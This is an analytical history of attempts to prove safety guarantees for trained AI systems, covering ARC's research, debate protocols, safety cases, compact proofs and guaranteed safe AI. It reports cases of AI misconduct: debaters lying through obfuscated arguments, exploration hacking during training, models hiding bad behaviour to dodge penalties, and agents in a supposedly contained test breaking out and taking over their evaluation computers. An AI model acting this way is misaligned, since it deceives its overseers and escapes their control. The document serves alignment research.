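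The compression argument needs an average-case method for networks that can carry out any computation, because the compressed description is a program that the estimator must handle. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, can carry out any computation, but MLPs of fixed depth can't. Neyman expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to handle than random MLPs, since reusing weights lets interesting structure arise by chance. ARC has no method for them yet.

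## 2018 to 2026: other attempts at guarantees for learned systems

ARC's best theorems cover networks with random weights, but its safety plan needs results about trained ones. That gap might come from ARC's unusual tool, the heuristic explanation, or it might be a problem for anyone who accepts deep learning and still wants a guarantee. Of the tools other groups have tried, debate has the most theory behind it, and it doesn't involve looking inside a network. Its theorists design a game for AI systems to play in training and try to prove that honesty is a winning strategy.

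### A judge who checks one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) analyzes how far debate could extend a human judge's abilities by replacing the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, the algorithm can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If an AI can show it a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. If a second AI can attack that solution, the algorithm can answer still more questions, and each further turn leads to a class of problems that complexity theorists believe to be larger. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play by both AIs, the algorithm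 reaches the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Alice states a total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. She splits that half the same way, and they continue. After about a thousand rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

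The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and no known method could count that many primes. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they regarded as an empirical question. Their one experiment used a judge that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

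### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters at first won by being evasive or ambiguous, and stricter rules stopped this. But dishonest debaters could also build a long argument that contained a mistake without knowing where it was. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not find the mistake either.

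Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, the unfactorised number from Christiano's example of a secret signal. The honest debater cites a test showing that the number has factors, and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which could factorise RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

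In this example a judge might notice that one argument is much less natural than the other. Barnes and Christiano found no such sign in the physics debates. To defend a wrong answer, a dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could use this strategy on every question they had studied.

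This greatly weakens the theorem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those with a written argument that a fast randomised checker can verify. Experts know many things that they could never write out in this way for a layperson, because their knowledge relies on concepts they learned from experience. A model may have knowledge of this kind too, and ELK, a year later, was about that knowledge.

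Theorists had known since 2018 that the assumption of unlimited debaters was unrealistic. The experiment showed that ordinary people could exploit it in plain English.

### An honest debater with limited time

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for a game that an honest debater can win with polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. They modelled human judgement as an oracle that answers any question, and counted how often the judge has to consult it.

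In the simplest version of the debate, one debater writes out every step of a long computation, the other points to a step and claims it is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater always wins and does work proportional to T log T for a computation of T steps, while the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is.

Human raters give varying answers, so in another version the first debater predicts what share of them will give each answer. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater leaves out a study and predicts that three in four raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater objects, raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

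Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and not with the length of the computation. Even at K = 1, though, the published protocol would require people to answer the disputed question about 20 million times. The computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and neither set seems to have been chosen with the cost of human labour in mind.

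A more basic limit is that the theorem requires a full written argument that people could check line by line if they had the time. It also doesn't cover judges who are consistently wrong about some questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only a number of places in the transcript proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. This saves the judge's time but doesn't help an honest debater who can't find the flaw.

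### Asking for odds

The main attraction of the 2018 game was that debaters only had to expand one branch of the argument, and they lose this if they have to write out everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to expanding one branch and makes one debater's job easier. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. She gains if his later estimates, or the human's verdict in the last round, differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.

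Suppose Alice produces ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscation, because whichever subclaim she picks is probably true. Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.1, and if she does the same thing again it will be off by at most 0.01.

The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the depth of the debate, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its parts. If Alice is honest and can answer every subclaim, then on nearly all questions she can expect a reward of at least

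1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

Pr[Alice is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η shrinks as Bob gets more computation. Lying therefore pays less on average.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to hold has ρ = 10, because a single mistake, equally likely to be in any step, makes each step wrong with probability only 1/10 but always ruins the conclusion.

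This greatly affects training. With ten subclaims at each of four levels, there are 10,000 smallest steps. If ρ is 2, honesty earns at least 1/32. If ρ is 10, the guarantee falls to 1/100,000, and the trainers may need on the order of 10,000 debates to get a useful signal, about as many as there are steps to check. The protocol therefore helps with conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence but hardly helps with long chains of deductions. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters supply machine-checked proofs instead.

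Their first version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, which nobody could have caught in a failure story, and the July 2026 revision has the definition given here.

As in ARC's work, the result holds on average over questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that an average-case analysis is necessary, though they haven't proved it. The result also shows that a good Bob exists without showing how to get one. The proof constructs him by a form of gradient descent that needs the correct answers at every step, and computing them would take an exponential amount of computation. ARC has the same problem with advice, which may exist but take too much computation to find. The bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

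Beth Barnes, who had run the 2020 experiments, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a judge can always be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that it is hard to do so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol managed this for her original examples. She wanted experiments with well-trained, deeply engaged judges and a high standard of reliability. Irving agreed, and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

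Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is a much stronger model, the guarantee fails.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked out what would have to be true for debate to support a safety case. They imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

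The developers would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play.
- An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- The share stays small in use, because the debates and the training continue.
- In this setting, so few mistakes cannot add up to a disaster.

Theorems about debate are mainly relevant to the second claim, and even for that claim someone has to check that human raters reward correct answers. The fourth claim relies on Christiano's idea of a low-stakes setting, which is plausible for a sealed data centre but wouldn't be for an agent with a bank account.

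The first claim is the weakest, because SGD may never find the best play, and the agent may avoid certain strong arguments in training so that SGD doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this avoidance exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to rule it out. They also believe it is the main way training could settle on the wrong strategy, but they call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence in their diagram empty.

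Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader complaint that alignment researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify systems that already exist, whereas engineers in industries such as aviation use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Proofs about a small transformer

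Proofs about debate concern the incentives a network faces in training. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on the accuracy of individual trained networks. These were one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a list of K numbers.

Running the network on every possible list gives its exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, for example, this takes 16.8 million runs, and each extra place in the list multiplies the count by 64. Understanding how the network works allows a shorter proof. If it pays most attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output, a proof can compare numbers two at a time, and there are only 4,096 pairs. But the explanation is never quite complete, so the accuracy the proof guarantees is lower than the true accuracy.

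Gross and colleagues compared proofs that used different amounts of understanding. Shorter proofs needed more understanding and generally gave looser limits, but more faithful explanations gave tighter ones. This result is useful for interpretability because it provides a numerical measure of how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing any explanation of a network's mechanism, regardless of how it was found, and lists work by Jaburi and colleagues from the same year as one of its uses.

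The obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors, the same build-up of worst-case error terms that had discouraged ARC from pursuing proofs. They also could not shorten the proof much for one part of the network, and they admit that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the network. As a remedy, they suggest giving up the worst-case assumption and settling for heuristic guarantees about the typical case, the approach ARC had already taken.

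### An experiment in near-zero failure

Redwood Research instead tried to remove failures through training. It built the violent-text filter described at the start of this history to show that adversarial training could make a network extremely reliable.

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people could safely recognise a catastrophe during training, but that checking every output in use would be too expensive. People might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs from a system that would produce hundreds of millions. Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so the researchers instead measured how often the filter failed on examples designed to fool it and how hard it was to find a new failure.

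Neither measure can show that the failure rate is near zero, because a filter may resist every attack the testers try and still fail on one they never thought of. Ziegler and colleagues accepted that current techniques might be unable to prevent every catastrophic failure. Their task was also easier than ELK in one respect, because anyone can recognise an injury in a story.

### A guarantee relative to a model

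The most ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

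The guarantee then depends on the world model, which has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Engineers might write a world model by hand for a narrow task, but they would probably have to train one for an AI that acts in society. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't show that a world model is safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes training world models that people can also analyse formally, but this is still mostly a vision.

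A trained world model also brings back the main problem of the ELK report, because a specification about a diamond is useless until someone can identify which part of the model represents the diamond.

### Whose difficulties?

| Approach | What it offers | For which systems | What nobody has proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Perfect play gives the right answer to any PSPACE problem | Debaters with unlimited computing power | That real debaters find it harder to lie than to refute a lie |
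| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | An honest debater with limited time wins, using few human judgements | Debaters who can write out a full argument that people could check | That human judgements are right and debaters can predict them |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Lying earns less than honesty on average | Two debaters of similar ability with a stable argument for the truth | That training finds the best play, and that important questions have stable arguments |
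| Compact proofs (2024) | A lower limit on accuracy | One-layer transformers on a toy task | That the limits stay useful for large networks |
| Redwood's filter (2022) | No guarantee, only measured resistance to attacks | One text filter | That people in testing find the failures that matter in use |
| Guaranteed safe AI (2024) | The system meets a specification inside a world model | Any system with a suitable model, specification and verifier | That the model includes every effect that matters |

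Most of ARC's difficulties don't seem unique to ARC. Of these results, only the compact proofs prove anything about a particular trained network, and they cover only single-layer networks. The debate theorems assume very little about a network's internals, so they apply to networks of any size but can't show what SGD will produce. ARC's theorems on random networks can't show this either.

One clear advantage of debate is that its theorists have had exact definitions since 2018, which twice allowed them to find the assumption that was failing and replace it. ARC worked on explanations for three years before it had a similarly exact target, and it is responsible for that part of its trouble.

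The two programmes may also depend on each other. UK AISI's researchers strongly expect that ruling out exploration hacking will require new techniques that examine the network's internals, and they list formal heuristic explanations among the candidates. The institute also funds alignment research elsewhere through *The Alignment Project*, which has offered grants of up to £1 million and has funded ARC. The fund began with £15 million, when, by Transformer's count, the largest philanthropic funder in the field had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in a year. It has since grown to over £27 million, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its backers.

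## Since summer 2026: the present case for and against the research

Christiano left ARC in 2024 and became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. His essay *Returning to ARC* (2026) is the clearest argument yet for doing this work while AI companies have so many urgent problems.

### A backup plan

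In 2021 Christiano reasoned about the worst case partly because nobody knew how trained networks would turn out. He now has some evidence, which worries him. Developers train models to succeed at tasks, and the models sometimes succeed, or appear to, by doing things nobody intended. Developers then penalise the bad behaviour they notice. This may teach a model to behave well, or to avoid penalties, for instance by keeping people from noticing its bad behaviour. A powerful enough model that has learned to avoid penalties might take control from its developers so that it can cheat without being penalised.

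Most current alignment research, in his account, tries to influence how models generalise, to monitor and restrain them, or to detect misalignment. He thinks this is good work, but that its methods could fail together. Capable models might end up chasing reward however developers adjust the training. Better monitoring won't help much if people can't recognise a malicious act even when someone points it out. And developers may detect misalignment without knowing how to fix it.

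Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. When a reader asked what "break down" meant, he said that developers could no longer use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. His definition keeps the demand for competitiveness from 2021, but he now gives the worst case a probability, and ARC's work has become insurance against it.

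If the methods do fail, he expects people to have months or years to find new ones, and to spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems might help, but their conceptual work may still be "slop" that looks good in the short run. He therefore wants some people to start working on replacements now. He also doubts that watching the old methods fail would suggest what to do next, because a model that hacks a company for reward and one that attacks a government could be doing much the same thing at different levels of ability.

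### Two bets

ARC plans to explain a network and then train it against what the explanation predicts. Christiano says the plan's success depends mainly on two bets.

The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, a broad form of the no-coincidence principle. Christiano thinks this is very likely true. Suppose you simulate billiard balls and find, to your surprise, that they gather on one side of the table. In essentially every such case, he writes, people have eventually found an analysis that roughly agrees with the experiment. Neural networks are the exception so far. For example, we can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves problems of some simple type, but we can't work out that rate from its weights. He thinks the only difference between networks and other computations is that networks are much more complicated.

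The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people mostly remember the surprises they managed to explain. They also tend to study systems simple enough that they have a chance of explaining them, but a network with trillions of weights was not selected for that reason.

Christiano's second bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes gradient descent can also find their explanations, once somebody knows how to set up the search. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

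There is still little evidence from ARC's own work. Christiano told a reader that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the small trained networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. He doubts that any other interpretability method can explain them, but thinks ARC at least knows that it hasn't finished. ARC is prepared to drop a method if the compute it needs grows faster than the compute needed for training.

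Another reader asked what use an explanation of a chess program would be if no human could read it. Christiano answered that it should help people notice when the program decides not to play well, besides predicting results with less computation than playing the games. The estimator would never label a game as one where the program "isn't trying", but its estimate of the chance of winning would fall in such games, because a correct explanation has to include whatever causes the losses. To detect a takeover attempt, people could use the estimated probability that an investigation of some incident would find something badly wrong. That estimate should jump when an attempt begins.

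### What the probabilities imply

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real data, and to get estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that in October he still put ARC's chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50.

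He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years lowers the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent, or 0.4 percentage points. If the whole gain came from the one-in-ten chance of success, success would have to lower the risk from 20 to about 16 per cent. He also includes some smaller benefits, and he counts only what ARC adds by doing the work now. These are one informed person's guesses, and the 20 per cent is an illustration. But they are a reasonable answer to anyone who would reject the research because it has a 90 per cent chance of failure, since a small cut in a very large risk may be worth more than most projects of ARC's size achieve.

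Christiano gave one of the main arguments against joining ARC. In the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases, existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, but developers might apply them badly and lose control anyway. He thinks developers could push those methods much harder than they do now, and he says a technical person should work on that by default. His case for ARC therefore supports a few people doing this work and depends on most of the field doing something else.

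He also calls the bet specific and falsifiable. If ARC fails, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. This is more believable now that ARC measures its estimators against sampling.

But Christiano had given the earlier theory a deadline, the end of 2022, and ARC then moved to a different problem. The present target is harder to change, but nobody has said which result would count as failure. If a network with 432 weights is still unexplained in another year, that would suggest the second bet is a bad one, but wouldn't refute it, since a better search might still exist. A published list of networks to explain, with deadlines, would make the claim easier to test.

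ARC may also have less time than the essay implied. In three public lectures in November, which appear in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and that developers may need to slow down or stop. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi quotes him as seeing perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If those estimates are right, ARC could learn whether its bet is succeeding at about the time the answer stops being useful. A slowdown would help all alignment research, especially the work that is furthest from completion.

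### The case for experiments

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also reassesses his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment. He is mostly proud of the essay and thinks it describes 2026 well, but he thinks it focused too much on inventing new methods and that he underrated scientific understanding. He now believes that building this understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods. This brings him much closer to the experimenters on how the field as a whole should spend its time.

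Some experimenters would go further. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports several of their arguments, though with doubts that they are enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks that models pick up a good understanding of human values from human text, and that people can learn from repeated failures at alignment because progress is too smooth for one new model to gain a decisive advantage. In January 2026, even David Dalrymple, who proposed guaranteed safe AI, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, assuming no further progress on alignment, from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

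AI systems can now do some of this experimental work. In an August 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described AI agents that look for ways to reduce a particular fault in a model, such as deception. The team scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original safety score and a perfect score. The agents reduced all ten faults they were given while preserving the model's capabilities. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, held up in an audit that used long conversations, and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

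ARC has no comparable result on a working language model. The transfer to a larger model and a different test also makes it less likely that the agents only found a way to raise one score. But every test measured behaviour, which a deceptively aligned model would control. The Anthropic experiments are evidence that training against observed faults can generalise well in present models, but they can't show that it will in a model that knows what the audit is for.

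In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training, the kind of structured argument that UK AISI's researchers had sketched for debate. One source of evidence for such a case has been the reasoning that models write out before they act, which people or other models can read. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours (2026) went further in October, writing that OpenAI's models are becoming unmonitorable. If so, experimenters may lose this method within a few generations of models, and a worst-case method is supposed to keep working after that kind of loss.

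The summer's security incidents further weakened the optimists' case. In July, during a supposedly contained OpenAI test, agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. The harm was small and repairable, however, so Garriga-Alonso's claim that we can fail and learn has held so far.

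One reader of *Returning to ARC* thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods. The reader argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning in settings loosely associated with good behaviour, and that the recent incidents had happened at roughly similar rates in all models, although the companies differ greatly in their approach to alignment and their spending on it. Christiano replied that he does count this kind of training as an existing technique, and that he thinks it is more likely to help than the reader does. Neither offered data that would settle the disagreement. If the reader is right about the rates, that is evidence that the field's experiments have changed deployed models less than their published results suggest.

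### Automating the theory

In his essay, Christiano advertises for someone to lead the automation of ARC's work. ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance, and he wants ARC to automate itself as fast as possible. Progress in mathematics over the following months made that goal sound more realistic.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. Less than a day later it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 more and that, according to its representative, it had released about half of the results without full verification. The small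 number of withdrawals reflects only errors that somebody had already found, so it shows little about how many remain.

Verification went much better in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist, said no human yet fully understands it. This would not be a problem for ARC, which doesn't need its explanations to be readable either.

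The proof bears on an example in Winer's 2026 overview for ARC. He estimates what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. The estimate assumes that whether one number has an even count is unrelated to whether another does. He described this assumption as unproved but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. So the new proof supports a guess that ARC would have made without it. This is encouraging for heuristic arguments, but it also shows that a proof can add little to an estimate that was already good.

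Lean could check the proof so quickly because its library already contained a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of ARC's problems are stated that precisely, such as its theorems about random networks. Others have a score, such as the error of an estimator on a given network. An AI can work on both kinds, and people can tell whether it has succeeded. But nobody has a precise statement of the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, or a definition of "mechanistic" that ARC could enforce in its contest.

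The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that this difference determines which alignment research will be easy to automate. Some research only has to raise a number. Some resembles ordinary science, where experiments or formal methods can test an idea once someone has had it. He calls the rest conceptual research, meaning work that neither experiments nor formal methods help much to evaluate. Relativity took deep thought but doesn't count as conceptual research, because people could test its predictions. Carlsmith expects the most trouble with conceptual research, since people have a poor record of judging philosophy and forecasts. One critic replied that ordinary science has the problem too. You can usually check whether a gap that an AI points out in an analysis is real, but you can't check its report that nothing is missing.

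A comment under Christiano's essay shows how this might go wrong. A reader claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-weight network directly from its weights, which ARC itself can't yet do well. The reader's description, written by a language model, gave an accuracy of 0.953019 and reported exactly the same figure from sampling. But an estimate from a million random samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, so agreement to six decimal places suggests that the calculation sorted the same sampled cases instead of predicting them. The code was private, but the reader offered to show it to ARC, and the claim may be sounder than its description suggests. Someone at ARC would have to take the time to check, and inexpensive research by AI will produce many more claims like it.

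AI's ability to do mathematics therefore helps the work ARC has done since 2025 much more than its earlier work. It doesn't clearly help theory more than experiment, because Anthropic's agents also had a score to raise. It may also leave ARC less time for its research. Zvi's account of the November interview lists AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research among the reasons Christiano came to expect faster progress towards superintelligence.

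### Aligned to what?

Even a perfect estimator needs a mathematically defined quantity to estimate. ARC's plan calls for a function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. The function may be far too slow to use in practice, but someone still has to define it. Winer considers defining it the most neglected part of the agenda and writes that ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

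He sees two broad options, which the best current plans combine. An AI can defer to what its user will later decide, or to its own guess about what an idealised version of the user would decide. Winer prefers a modest form of this, much like the ELK report's, in which the AI keeps the user safe, helps them learn about the world and leaves hard questions to their future self. The technical difficulty is that an AI can raise its score either by making the world better or by persuading the user that it has. A solution has to protect the user's later judgement from the AI's influence, and ARC has not worked out how.

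A reader of *Returning to ARC* thought there was a more basic problem. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted, what they were mistaken about and who else is affected. Those facts are not in the weights, so on this view a complete explanation of the network wouldn't reveal whether it is aligned. This is right, but ARC can partly answer it. A narrow question, such as whether an AI is about to disable its monitors, needs no theory of what people want, and the reader agreed that explanations could give strong assurance about such bounded properties. The objection is stronger against the larger hope of training a model on the explanation until it is aligned in general.

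In his replies, Christiano described the order of ARC's work. ARC is now explaining purely computational phenomena, where every question has an exact meaning. Next it will turn to things people can easily observe and define. After that, it will try to refer to facts that nobody can define directly, perhaps by describing the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in the camera images. He needs this last step to handle an AI that takes over so skilfully that an investigation would find nothing wrong. He has some ideas about why it should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

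Winer expects it will be years before ARC can test any method for choosing the target. Working on the question takes a strong grasp of ARC's techniques and decent knowledge of the rest of alignment, and he knows of few people who have both. He hopes to become one of them.
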